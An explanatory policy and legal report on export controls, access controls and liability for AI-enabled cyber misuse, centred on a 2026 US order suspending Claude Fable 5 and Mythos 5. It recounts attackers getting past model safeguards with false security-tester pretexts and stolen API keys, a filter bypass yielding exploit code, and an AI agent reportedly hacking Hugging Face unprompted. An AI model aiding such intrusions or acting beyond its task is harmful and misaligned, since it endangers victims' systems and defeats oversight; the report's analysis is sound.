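# Export controls, mandatory access controls and liability as tools against cyber misuse of advanced AI models

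## AI-assisted cyber misuse and the three legal instruments

Advanced AI models can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them, which helps both defenders repairing programs and attackers breaking into them. Cyber misuse is the deliberate use of an AI model to break into or damage computer systems without permission, or to extort their owners. Governments have three main legal instruments against it. Export controls restrict the transfer of a model to foreign countries or persons, mandatory access controls restrict who may use it, and liability requires someone to pay for damage caused by misuse. All three are familiar from older goods such as weapons, medicines and cars, but AI models do not closely match any of these precedents.

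### One flaw, two uses

A program for managing servers over the web might ask administrators for a password and then a code from their phone, but have a bug that lets a visitor skip the code. To fix the bug, the maintainers must know where it is and what kind of request triggers it, and they will usually want a working demonstration, which security researchers call an exploit. An attacker needs the same things. The finding is dual use, meaning that it is equally useful for repair and attack. The difference depends on who holds it and whether the system's owner has agreed, and a request to an AI model may not include either fact.

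In a very similar case in spring 2026, a criminal group used AI to build an exploit for a flaw of this kind in a popular open-source administration tool and planned to use it on a mass scale, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). The flaw was a zero-day, meaning the software's makers did not yet know about it. Google's analysts told the vendor, which issued a patch. Errors in the criminals' own work probably hampered them too.

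A public patch reveals the flaw it fixes to anyone who compares the old code with the new, which makes every unpatched machine easier to attack. Hundreds of purported exploits appeared within days after the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, patched two flaws on 21 October 2026 (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Most did not work, and AI had probably written them. Google counted 22 zero-days in attackers' hands in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. These counts cannot show how much of the rise is due to AI.

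Opinions differ on whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that David Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), expects attackers to benefit more in the short term because autonomous defences are still immature. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has argued that the same capabilities will let defenders find and fix flaws in important software and write new software with far fewer flaws. Both could be right, because repairing the world's software takes longer than attacking the parts not yet repaired.

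### Developers, hosts, deployers and users

Up to four parties stand between a model and the victim of an attack. The developer trains the model, the host runs it on servers, the deployer builds a product on it, and the user gives it instructions. One company can fill several of these roles, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, its programming tool. In other cases, different parties fill them. For example, a software firm may build a service on another company's model, and a thief may then steal the firm's API key (the secret string that identifies a customer to the host). The thief becomes a user of the model without anyone having accepted them as a customer.

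How much these parties can do about misuse depends on where the model runs. A working model consists of its architecture, some code and its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. A hosted model stays on its provider's computers and customers use it over the internet, so the provider can monitor requests and close accounts. The provider can also maintain safeguards, which are trained refusals, filters and monitoring meant to stop the model from helping with harmful requests. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. Its developer cannot recall copies or see how people use them on their own machines. Companies also host open-weight models and can monitor their own customers, but a customer who wants to avoid monitoring can move to private hardware. Controls on hosted models are therefore more useful the further open-weight models lag behind them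 in capability.

### What attackers have done

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed an espionage operation on its own service, and the case brought AI-assisted cyber misuse to wide attention. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a few successful intrusions.

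Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, from mapping the targets' systems to sorting stolen data by intelligence value. People picked the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to intrusion, and decided which data to take. In one sequence Anthropic described, Claude worked for one to four hours and its human supervisor for two to ten minutes. The operators got past the safeguards by falsely telling Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. The company spent ten days tracing the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified victims and authorities.

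Anthropic derived the 80 to 90 percent figure from the tempo and volume of requests in its own records, which the public cannot inspect. The model often produced exaggerated findings and sometimes listed credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

A year later the method had spread well beyond state services. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including thefts by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands money to keep it private. Some affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identifiers and millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to press for a ransom. Another affiliate broke into a software company, extracted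 the data of about 200 of its customers, and also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. AI agents (models that carry out a long series of actions by themselves) did nearly all of that work. The criminals set general goals and often did not understand the systems they were stealing from.

Anthropic detected and banned accounts here too, but the affiliates got around the bans by stealing API keys from victims and using them to run their next attacks. One attacker used a stolen key for roughly three weeks, at the victim's expense and under the victim's name. A separate campaign targeted about fifty organisations. Two of its operators were undergraduates at a Chinese university, and one of the group's automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable,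 so they are not a sample of ordinary misuse.

The European Commission noticed the first signs of a cyberattack on 22 October 2026. Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, cites reports that its personnel systems, including payroll and medical reimbursements, were disrupted for more than ten days; the Commission had taken several services offline as a protective measure. It later warned users of a training website that the attackers had taken names and email addresses, but could not yet say how many (ABC News, *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack*, 2026).

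Politico identified the tool as ARTEX, an open-source attack framework that appeared in July 2026 and relies on commercial AI models. The Commission has not confirmed this. CERT-EU, which handles cybersecurity for the EU institutions, wrote only that ARTEX had "highly likely" been used among the organisations it serves. The public therefore knows the victim, the date and probably the framework, but not which model the attacker used, through whose account, or on whose behalf. In Anthropic's cases, the model and the accounts were known from the start, but most of the victims are unnamed.

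Attacks also need less human supervision than they did in 2025. In November 2026 Google's analysts described a system that went from vulnerability research to intrusion with no person involved at any stage. They believe it is the first of its kind, and its targets included French websites. Otto notes that the analysts attributed it to Russian speakers based on comments in the code, and that they named no group or state. Such attacks leave obvious traces, which helps defenders as long as attackers prefer speed to stealth.

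It is hard to say how common AI-assisted cyber misuse is. In November 2026, Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks by AI agents, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Four succeeded, two of them against operators of critical infrastructure, without major disruption. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3 percent of them used AI for offensive tooling such as malware. The broadest count, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), had 289 published reports by 17 November 2026, 177 of them from that year. The count includes only incidents that somebody noticed and wrote up, so growing press interest would also raise it.

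The NCSC's assessment bears most directly on the law. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but Martin quotes its finding that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". They include passwords accidentally left in published code and services that require no login. On this view, AI has made old kinds of attack faster and cheaper, and better security maintenance would have stopped nearly all of them. That argument would help a defendant in court. It is weaker as a reason to do nothing, since a great many organisations neglect this maintenance and have escaped attack only because attackers lacked the time to find them.

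### The Mythos announcement

Official concern grew sharply in 2026 after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Over a few weeks, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* (2026), the model could also turn such flaws into working exploits with no human help after the first instruction. Anthropic withheld it from general release and gave access to selected organisations, including operators of critical infrastructure, under a defensive programme called Project Glasswing.

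The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, called the presentation "very much a PR play" that reporters were repeating without much scrutiny. Governments still had reason to pay attention, because ministries and power companies, like other organisations, rely on the affected software, and a private firm had decided by itself who would get the means to inspect it. Anthropic also attributed the model's hacking skill to its general skill with code, so other developers could expect the same skill in their own models as those improved at programming. In June, the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform attack and defence within months. The same month, the US issued an export order against two later Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos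 5.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models up to August 2026. The attackers in its published cases used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which were available to ordinary customers. The restrictions and extra safeguards on the stronger models may have worked, but a legal control confined to the strongest models would have prevented none of those attacks.

### Misuse and unintended agent action

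In the summer of 2026, an AI agent from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, hacked Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share models. This was unintended agent action, meaning harm that an AI agent causes without anyone instructing it to. California sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's law against unfair and unlawful business practices. The state alleges that company officials admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

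Misuse and unintended agent actions may look the same in the loss they cause a victim, but their legal positions differ. In a misuse case, someone who meant to do harm stands between the developer and the victim, so a court must ask whether the developer should answer for another person's crime. When an agent causes harm unintentionally, there is no such wrongdoer, and the company that ran the agent is the obvious defendant. Prevention also differs, because customer identity checks and export licences do nothing about an agent that escapes from a developer's own test. Recent liability bills nevertheless tend to put both kinds of harm under one heading, which makes it easy to use evidence about one in arguments about the other.

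### Three instruments and three tests

The instruments act at different moments and bind different parties:

- Export control acts before a transfer. A government requires a licence before a controlled item goes to certain countries or persons, and the duty falls on whoever sends it, usually the developer or host.
- Access control acts at the point of use. It is a rule about who may use a model or one of its capabilities, and the host or deployer has to apply it to each user. Project Glasswing is a voluntary access control, because Anthropic chose it. The control becomes mandatory when a law or a government order imposes it.
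- Liability acts after harm. A court orders a party to compensate the victim, and the prospect of such an order may make developers and hosts more careful beforehand. It is the only instrument of the three that pays the victim anything.

The three instruments can overlap. A government may grant an export licence on condition that the host verifies its users, and a host that skipped verification may later have to explain that failure in court.

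Export controls, mandatory access controls and liability are very different instruments, but they can be compared by which attackers each one reaches, what evidence it requires, and what burden it places on legitimate users.

The documented attackers are a mixed group. A rule aimed at hostile countries targets state services like the one Anthropic caught in 2025, but it would probably miss a person working from an allied country, and one of the ShinyHunters affiliates was a French speaker. Identity checks could expose someone who falsely claims to work for a security firm, but they are much less useful against a thief with a real customer's key. American rules for American developers do little to constrain the attacker whom Unit 42, a threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found running a hacking campaign through a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

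The later an instrument acts, the harder it is to get the evidence it requires. An exporter needs to know who will receive the model and where, and a host needs to know who its users are and what they are doing. A victim who sues needs far more evidence, starting with which model was used. Only 119 of the 289 reports in *AI Hacking Incidents* name a model. The host, a likely defendant, usually has the records needed to establish these facts, or the attacker has them if they ran an open-weight model on their own computer.

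Restrictions burden legitimate users because attackers and defenders need the same capabilities. Companies pay penetration testers to attack their systems and report what they find, and the spies behind the 2025 espionage campaign posed as such testers. A host that stops trusting this claim will also turn away honest testers, or make them wait while it checks their credentials. Larger security firms can tolerate the delay, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used program in the evenings may give up and leave its flaws unfixed. Incident response would suffer too. Anthropic's investigators, for example, relied heavily on Claude to analyze the data from the espionage campaign.

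## When giving access to an AI model counts as an export

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign person used Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order treated the use of a hosted model as an export, which American law had not clearly done before. Export rules developed around goods, blueprints and files, which are transferred to the recipient. Someone who queries a hosted model receives an answer, but the model itself stays on its server.

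### How the export rules work

Three American departments share responsibility for export controls (Cremean, 2025, *AI Export Controls*). The State Department licenses weapons, the Treasury administers sanctions, and the Commerce Department handles dual-use commercial products. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

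The EAR apply to "items", meaning commodities, software and technology. Technology here means information needed to develop, produce or use an item, such as the design drawings for a turbine blade. Items of American origin are generally "subject to the EAR", but most can leave the country without a licence. Whether an exporter needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

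The exporter starts with the Commerce Control List, which gives each listed item a classification number. Encryption software, for example, is 5D002, where the 5 stands for telecommunications and information security and the D for software. Each entry lists the reasons for control, and the exporter checks these against a chart of countries, so the same product may need a licence for China but not for Canada.

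An unlisted item can still need a licence because of its end use or end user. Section 744.22 of the EAR, for instance, requires a licence to export any item subject to the EAR if the exporter knows it is meant for the military intelligence service of certain countries. An ordinary spreadsheet program would need a licence if the buyer were the GRU, Russia's military intelligence directorate. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter cannot avoid the requirement by ignoring obvious signs.

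BIS can also send a company an is-informed letter, which tells it that particular exports now need a licence. The requirement applies immediately, with no public comment period. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) notes that BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. A company that receives a letter can apply for a licence, but under section 744.22 BIS reviews the application with a presumption of denial.

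### Export, deemed export and release

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines "export" in two ways that matter for AI models. The first is an actual shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, in any manner. The second is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which is a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently acquired citizenship or permanent residency. If a company in Texas shows controlled designs to an engineer who was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen, it has exported them to Canada. Broadly, a foreign person is anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and the term also covers companies incorporated outside the United States.

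The deemed-export branch covers source code, which programmers write and read, but expressly excludes object code, the compiled version that a computer runs. Giving a compiled program to a foreign employee in Texas is therefore not a deemed export. Emailing the same program to Toronto is still an export, because the territorial branch has no such exception.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* says that a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item and the inspection reveals technology or source code, or when someone passes technology or source code to a foreign person in speech or writing. Seeing an item is therefore not always a release, since a visitor who walks past a machine may not learn how to build it.

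### Four acts under these definitions

A developer that copies a model's weights from Virginia to a data centre in Frankfurt has made an export, because a file has left the country. The Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have put some model weights on the control list, so whether the export needs a licence now depends mainly on the recipient, the intended use and any letter from BIS.

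Most commentators treat model weights as technology, and Rozenshtein calls them the cleanest fit for export control. If weights are technology, giving the files to a French researcher employed in San Francisco is a deemed export to France. Letting the researcher glimpse a few rows of numbers on a colleague's screen probably is not, because it reveals nothing usable. There is an argument that weights are not technology, because no person can read them as instructions for building anything and a computer executes them much as it executes object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes.

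On the ordinary reading of the definitions, letting a foreign user query a hosted model does not export the model. When a programmer in Lyon asks a model in Virginia to explain an error message, only the question and the explanation cross the border. The weights, architecture and source code stay in Virginia, and the programmer never sees them.

*Returning one answer that contains exploit code.* The same programmer now asks for a working exploit against an industrial controller and receives sixty lines of code. The model has not moved, but the code has left the United States, and sending it is an export if it is software or technology subject to the EAR. The host would then need a licence only if the control list covers that kind of code for France, or if an end-use rule or a letter applies.

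### The argument that access is an export

The June order depends on an argument with three premises:

1. The model is technology subject to the EAR.
2. A foreign person who queries the model receives a release of that technology.
3. The powers that Commerce cited allow it to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country.

If all three premises are true, Commerce may bar a host from serving any foreign user without a licence. An order covering only Chinese and Russian military intelligence would depend on only the first two.

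### Whether the model is technology

Commerce can easily show that a model is an item of some kind, and section 744.22 covers any item subject to the EAR, whether or not it is on the control list. The claim that the model is *technology* is harder to defend. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The firm adds that technology must be information necessary for developing, producing or using some other item, and that Commerce's letter did not identify one. The regulatory definition of technology includes the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier.

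Commerce could avoid this difficulty by classifying the model as software, but that would create two others. BIS has written that using software on a remote server is not an export of software, and compiled software is exempt from the deemed-export rule. The government therefore has to classify the model as "technology" to argue that a query releases anything.

### Whether a query releases the model

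BIS has addressed cloud services in three advisory opinions, which are letters answering a company's question about how the rules apply to its business. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) told a company offering grid and cloud computing that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider shipped no commodity, software or technology to the user. It added that the provider did not have to ask about customers' nationality and would not normally count as the exporter if a foreign user exported data produced on the system. DeButts (2014) explained that, in practice, the provider did not have to police what its users transferred.

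The 2011 opinion dealt with foreign system administrators working for a cloud company. BIS reasoned that because the company was not the exporter of its customers' data, it made no deemed export when those employees could see the data.

The *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) is the closest to the case of a hosted AI model. A company had asked BIS about an online shop where customers used software on the company's servers without downloading it. BIS replied that no software is exported, because the foreign user sends data to the server, which processes it and returns the results. It applied this even to foreign government agencies using restricted encryption software on a server in the United States. The description fits a hosted AI model very well, with the user's prompt as the data.

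These opinions help a host but do not settle the matter. BIS warned in 2009 that different facts could bring different obligations, and AI services differ from the service it considered then. That provider rented out machines and could not see what its customers ran on them, whereas an AI host supplies the program, can monitor requests, and sends back content its own model has generated. In 2014, BIS also left open the possibility that technology, unlike software, might be exported in this kind of setting. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) likewise warns cloud companies that remote access to controlled technology can be an export. If a user in Lyon opens a controlled design file stored in Virginia, the file's contents have reached France.

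In *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), a formal regulation that carries more weight than an advisory letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because such access does not reveal anything. A release occurs when the foreign person learns the technology. Three commenters wanted the text to say so more explicitly, but BIS declined because it thought the intent was already clear. BIS also wrote that the EAR do not control services as such, apart from a few provisions on matters like missiles and on items already involved in a violation.

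The government's best reply is that users can extract much of a model's ability through its answers. In distillation, someone sends a model a very large number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of doing this. If enough queries can reproduce what makes a model valuable, the government can argue that access gradually reveals the model.

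*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the June order, compares distilling a model to reconstructing source code from object code. Under the object-code exclusion, BIS does not treat handing over object code in the United States as a release of the source code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source through slow, difficult work. The essay argues that it would be odd to treat the possibility of distillation differently. This argument is strongest for foreign users inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is itself an export.

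The risk of distillation also does not justify an order this broad. The programmer in Lyon who asks about an error message has extracted almost nothing, and a host can look for distillation by watching for unusual volumes and patterns of requests. The 2016 rule is another difficulty for the government, because BIS wrote there that a hacker who takes technology from a database causes the release, and the person who stored it there does not. By analogy, a laboratory that secretly distils a model might need the licence, rather than the host, although the analogy is imperfect because the host itself sends out each answer.

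### Whether individual answers are technology

Rozenshtein suggests that some outputs may themselves be technology, if they contain information necessary to develop or use items that the EAR already cover, such as equipment and software for cyberattacks. The user plainly receives the output, so the government would not have to decide whether a query reveals the model and therefore counts as a release.

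This theory fits the danger much better than the claim about the whole model. A working exploit for a foreign ministry's server threatens the ministry far more than an attacker's mere access to Mythos 5 does. But the theory covers only some outputs, because a translated menu is not technology for a cyberattack, and neither is most help with programming. The *Harvard Law Review* essay objects that Commerce's letter named the two models and did not mention individual outputs or the controlled items they might help to produce. Outputs also do not exist until someone asks for them, so a ban on all access regulates potential releases, which BIS said in 2016 were not releases.

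A blanket ban would then have to be justified as prevention, on the grounds that the host's filters are too weak to stop the dangerous answers. Rozenshtein notes that Anthropic and the government disagreed on this point. The theory therefore turns a dispute about the word "export" into a factual dispute about safeguards. Complying answer by answer would also be difficult, because a host would have to recognise controlled information as the model writes it and know the reader's nationality. The 2009 opinion had relieved cloud companies of any duty to find out their users' nationality.

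### Whether the powers reach every foreign person

The premise about worldwide reach has the weakest support in the regulations. Commerce relied on section 744.22(b), which allows the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to require a licence for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk of use by, or diversion to, certain military intelligence services. The version of the rule last amended in 2022 covers the services of Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and those of two groups of embargoed countries that include Cuba, Iran and North Korea. It defines these services as intelligence or reconnaissance organisations of the armed forces, and a neighbouring section covers civilian spy agencies.

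Section 744.22 therefore doesn't come close to covering a nurse in Denmark. The government's best answer is the risk of diversion, because access sold to a Danish company could end up with the GRU, just as a chip sold to a trader in Dubai could end up in Moscow. Intelligence officers do not usually give their real names, and the espionage group that Anthropic caught in 2025 pretended to work for security firms.

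The answer is partly persuasive, and Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give the concern about military intelligence a factual basis. But the same reasoning would also justify restricting American customers, because criminals have stolen their API keys too. Any host with customers faces a risk of diversion, and a nationality rule does not remove it. Mayer Brown says it is unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or end use.

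Commerce also cited 50 U.S.C. 4817, the 2018 Act's section on emerging technology. This section is a better legal basis for a worldwide order because it has no country list. It also allows "interim controls", and the text on LegalFix gives the example of telling a person that an export needs a licence, which is almost exactly what an is-informed letter does.

The section authorises controls on technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies* requires the President to set up a process for identifying it. The process must include notice and comment, and officials must consider how far the technology has developed abroad, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether they would limit its spread. A court would want to know whether anyone had identified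 these models, or a class that includes them, through that process. The section also authorises controls on exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, so it does not make access an export if it was not one already.

The government has a practical advantage in court because, as Cremean argues, judges tend to uphold export decisions. They are reluctant to second-guess officials about national security. Since 2024, however, the Supreme Court has required judges to decide for themselves what a statute means when an agency's powers are in dispute. Judges would probably defer to Commerce on whether Mythos 5 is dangerous, but much less on whether a query is an export, where the department's own past statements are the best evidence against it.

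The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has another power that does not depend on an export. In the 2018 Act, Congress told the President to control what Americans do in connection with foreign military intelligence services, and BIS issued a rule to implement this in 2021. A host that knowingly helped the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, with its hacking could need a licence under such a rule even if nothing controlled crossed the border. This is a much more natural basis for regulating AI services than treating access as an export. It is also much narrower than the June order, because it covers support for particular intelligence services and would be hard to extend to every foreigner.

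### Published material and free speech

The EAR do not apply to unclassified technology or software that its owner has published. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *§ 734.7 Published* defines this as making it available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination, for example in a library, through a subscription that anyone may buy, or on a public website. During the 2016 revision, one commenter called internet posting a loophole, but BIS confirmed that published material falls outside the EAR.

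Weights that a developer has posted for anyone to download easily fit this exclusion, but it is less clear whether hosted models do. The *Harvard Law Review* essay suggests that Anthropic has a plausible defence here because its software was widely disseminated. However, the public could only use the model, and its weights stayed secret. If a host argues that a query reveals nothing about the model, it can hardly also argue that millions of queries have published it.

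Treating each query as a release of the model's technology also creates a problem for the government, because a host that sells queries to the whole public would then arguably have published that technology and taken it outside the EAR. Commerce could reply that hosts do restrict sales, since their terms usually exclude some countries and forbid customers to train competing models on the answers. That reply is reasonable for Fable 5 and stronger for Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use.

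The exclusion reflects a constitutional concern about making people ask for permission to publish. The leading case is Bernstein v. United States. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley in the early 1990s, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. He sued in 1995 and continued the case against the EAR after regulation of encryption exports moved to the Commerce Department.

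In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to communicate ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It therefore held that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official approval before speaking, and that they gave officials almost unlimited discretion without firm deadlines or proper court review. The well-known ruling is not binding, because the full appeals court agreed to rehear the case, which withdrew the panel's opinion, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before any rehearing. In 2000 another appeals court, in Junger v. Daley, also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it left open whether the government's security interests could justify the restriction.

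An AI host could use much of the reasoning in Bernstein. Requiring a licence for every foreign reader looks like a prior restraint if the model's answers are speech, and the June letter set no standard that a host could meet to have the restriction lifted. The case is a less certain guide to model weights, because the panel stressed that its ruling was narrow and expressed no view on object code. Exploit code is harder still, because a security researcher may publish it to explain a flaw and a thief may run the same text without reading it. Courts can protect the explanation and still let the government regulate the use, but a licensing rule that applies before anyone has read or run the code does not distinguish between them.

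The published-material exclusion also limits what any control on a model's answers could achieve. If a flaw and a working exploit are already on a public website, a model that repeats them is passing on published information. The exclusion would not cover an exploit for a zero-day that the model has just found, since nobody has published it.

### What the Remote Access Security Act implies

Congress has been considering a bill that would give BIS the power it claimed in June. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would add "remote access" to the activities BIS can license and punish under the 2018 Act, which already include exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country.

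The *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), as printed in the Congressional Record, defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item over a network from a place other than the item's physical location. The Commerce Secretary must also find that such use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. The bill would cover even negligent provision of access, but it preserves the existing standard for criminal guilt. One sponsor told the House that the bill concerned persons from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but the printed definition covers any foreign person. If a hosted model is an item subject to the EAR, a foreign person's query from Lyon would fall within that definition, without any need to establish that a release had occurred.

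The sponsors mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips that they are not allowed to buy. They also mentioned automated cyberattacks and tools for offensive cyber operations. Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced the bill, told the House that existing controls "do not apply to remote access of items".

Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both see the bill as a sign that present law does not cover remote access. It is some evidence of that, though not very strong. The Supreme Court has warned that a later Congress's views are an unreliable guide to what an earlier one meant, and the House alone cannot change the law. Legislators also sometimes pass bills to remove doubt about what the law already covers. The Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) says that the 2018 Act does not "explicitly" address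 remote access, which leaves open that it might do so implicitly. The advisory opinions and the 2016 rule are better evidence, because in them BIS was interpreting its own powers.

The bill was still awaiting a Senate vote on 30 July 2026, when Freshfields gave it a meaningful chance of passing, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill. An earlier version had stalled in the Senate after its introduction in 2024. According to PRIA's summary, *Remote Access Security Act*, the Senate version covers foreign use of "Infrastructure as a Service", which means rented computing power, to reach items on the Commerce Control List. A finished model that answers questions is a different kind of service, and a model that is not on that list would not qualify anyway. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate's definition of cloud infrastructure is too narrow even for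 controlling chips, the bill's original purpose. Congress could therefore pass the Senate version and still leave Commerce without clear authority over queries to a hosted model.

### Sanctions as an alternative

Sanctions law does not rely on the word "export". The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President, after declaring an emergency about a foreign threat, block a wide range of dealings with foreign countries and persons. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers the resulting sanctions, which can cover services. The *Harvard Law Review* essay notes that the Russia sanctions already cover some cloud-based services. In its 2009 opinion, which was favourable to the cloud company, BIS still warned that the company might need a Treasury licence to serve certain places or people.

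According to the essay, sanctions are an even weaker basis than the EAR for the June order. OFAC has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. An existing emergency order on information technology was designed for imports and aimed at foreign adversaries, and Denmark is not one. The Berman Amendment also bars the President from using the sanctions statute to restrict trade in "informational materials" such as books and films.

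A customer that sued over the June order has argued that Fable 5 and its outputs are informational materials. The argument is more plausible for the outputs than for the model itself. But OFAC's exception, as the essay describes it, covers materials that already exist, and a model generates its answer only after the user asks. The exception clearly covers a Russian reader who buys an existing manual on network security. If the same reader pays to have a model write a manual about a particular network, the transaction looks more like hiring a consultant, which sanctions can forbid.

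Sanctions can be useful against cyber misuse even though they fit poorly with the June order. The Treasury can put a hacking group or its members on a sanctions list, and American hosts must then refuse them service wherever the hackers are, with no need to debate weights or release. This works only if someone has identified the attackers. The ShinyHunters affiliates who ran their attacks on stolen API keys would have appeared in the host's records as the companies that owned the keys.

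## The June 2026 export order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an order based on its disputed theory that giving someone access to a model is an export. The order led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers worldwide. Some organisations got Mythos 5 back after two weeks, and Commerce withdrew the whole order on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to several conditions. The US government had never before used export controls to stop a commercial AI model that the public was already using.

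### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The general public could use Fable 5, but its filters blocked requests for help with hacking, along with many harmless requests. Only these safeguards kept the public from using Mythos 5's hacking ability. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of Project Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive work.

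According to two accounts from Anthropic's side, the government knew the release was coming. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told officials about it several times without hearing an objection, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A person close to the company told Freifeld of Reuters that officials had also helped test Fable 5 and had approved it.

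Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad before the order. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a dispute over military uses of Claude, after which the administration labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It also cites a Washington Post report that officials had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, to use Mythos, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

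On 11 June Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told senior officials that its researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating one. Axios reported that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

Anthropic and the government disagree about how much time and information the company had on Friday 12 June. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm, cited a national security threat without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Officials said they had spent hours asking the company to cooperate. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning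 from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Either way, the government first asked for a voluntary withdrawal and did not get one.

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) carries Bloomberg's report of the text. Until further notice, Anthropic needed an individual licence before it exported or transferred either model to any destination, or to any foreign person "wherever located". The requirement extended to foreign citizens on Anthropic's staff, even those working in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and explained how to apply.

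He gave very little explanation. Freifeld reports that he cited an unacceptable risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern obtaining the models, which is the legal test in the regulation he relied on. He gave no facts to show that the test was met. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a bypass and had to work out for itself which report had prompted the order.

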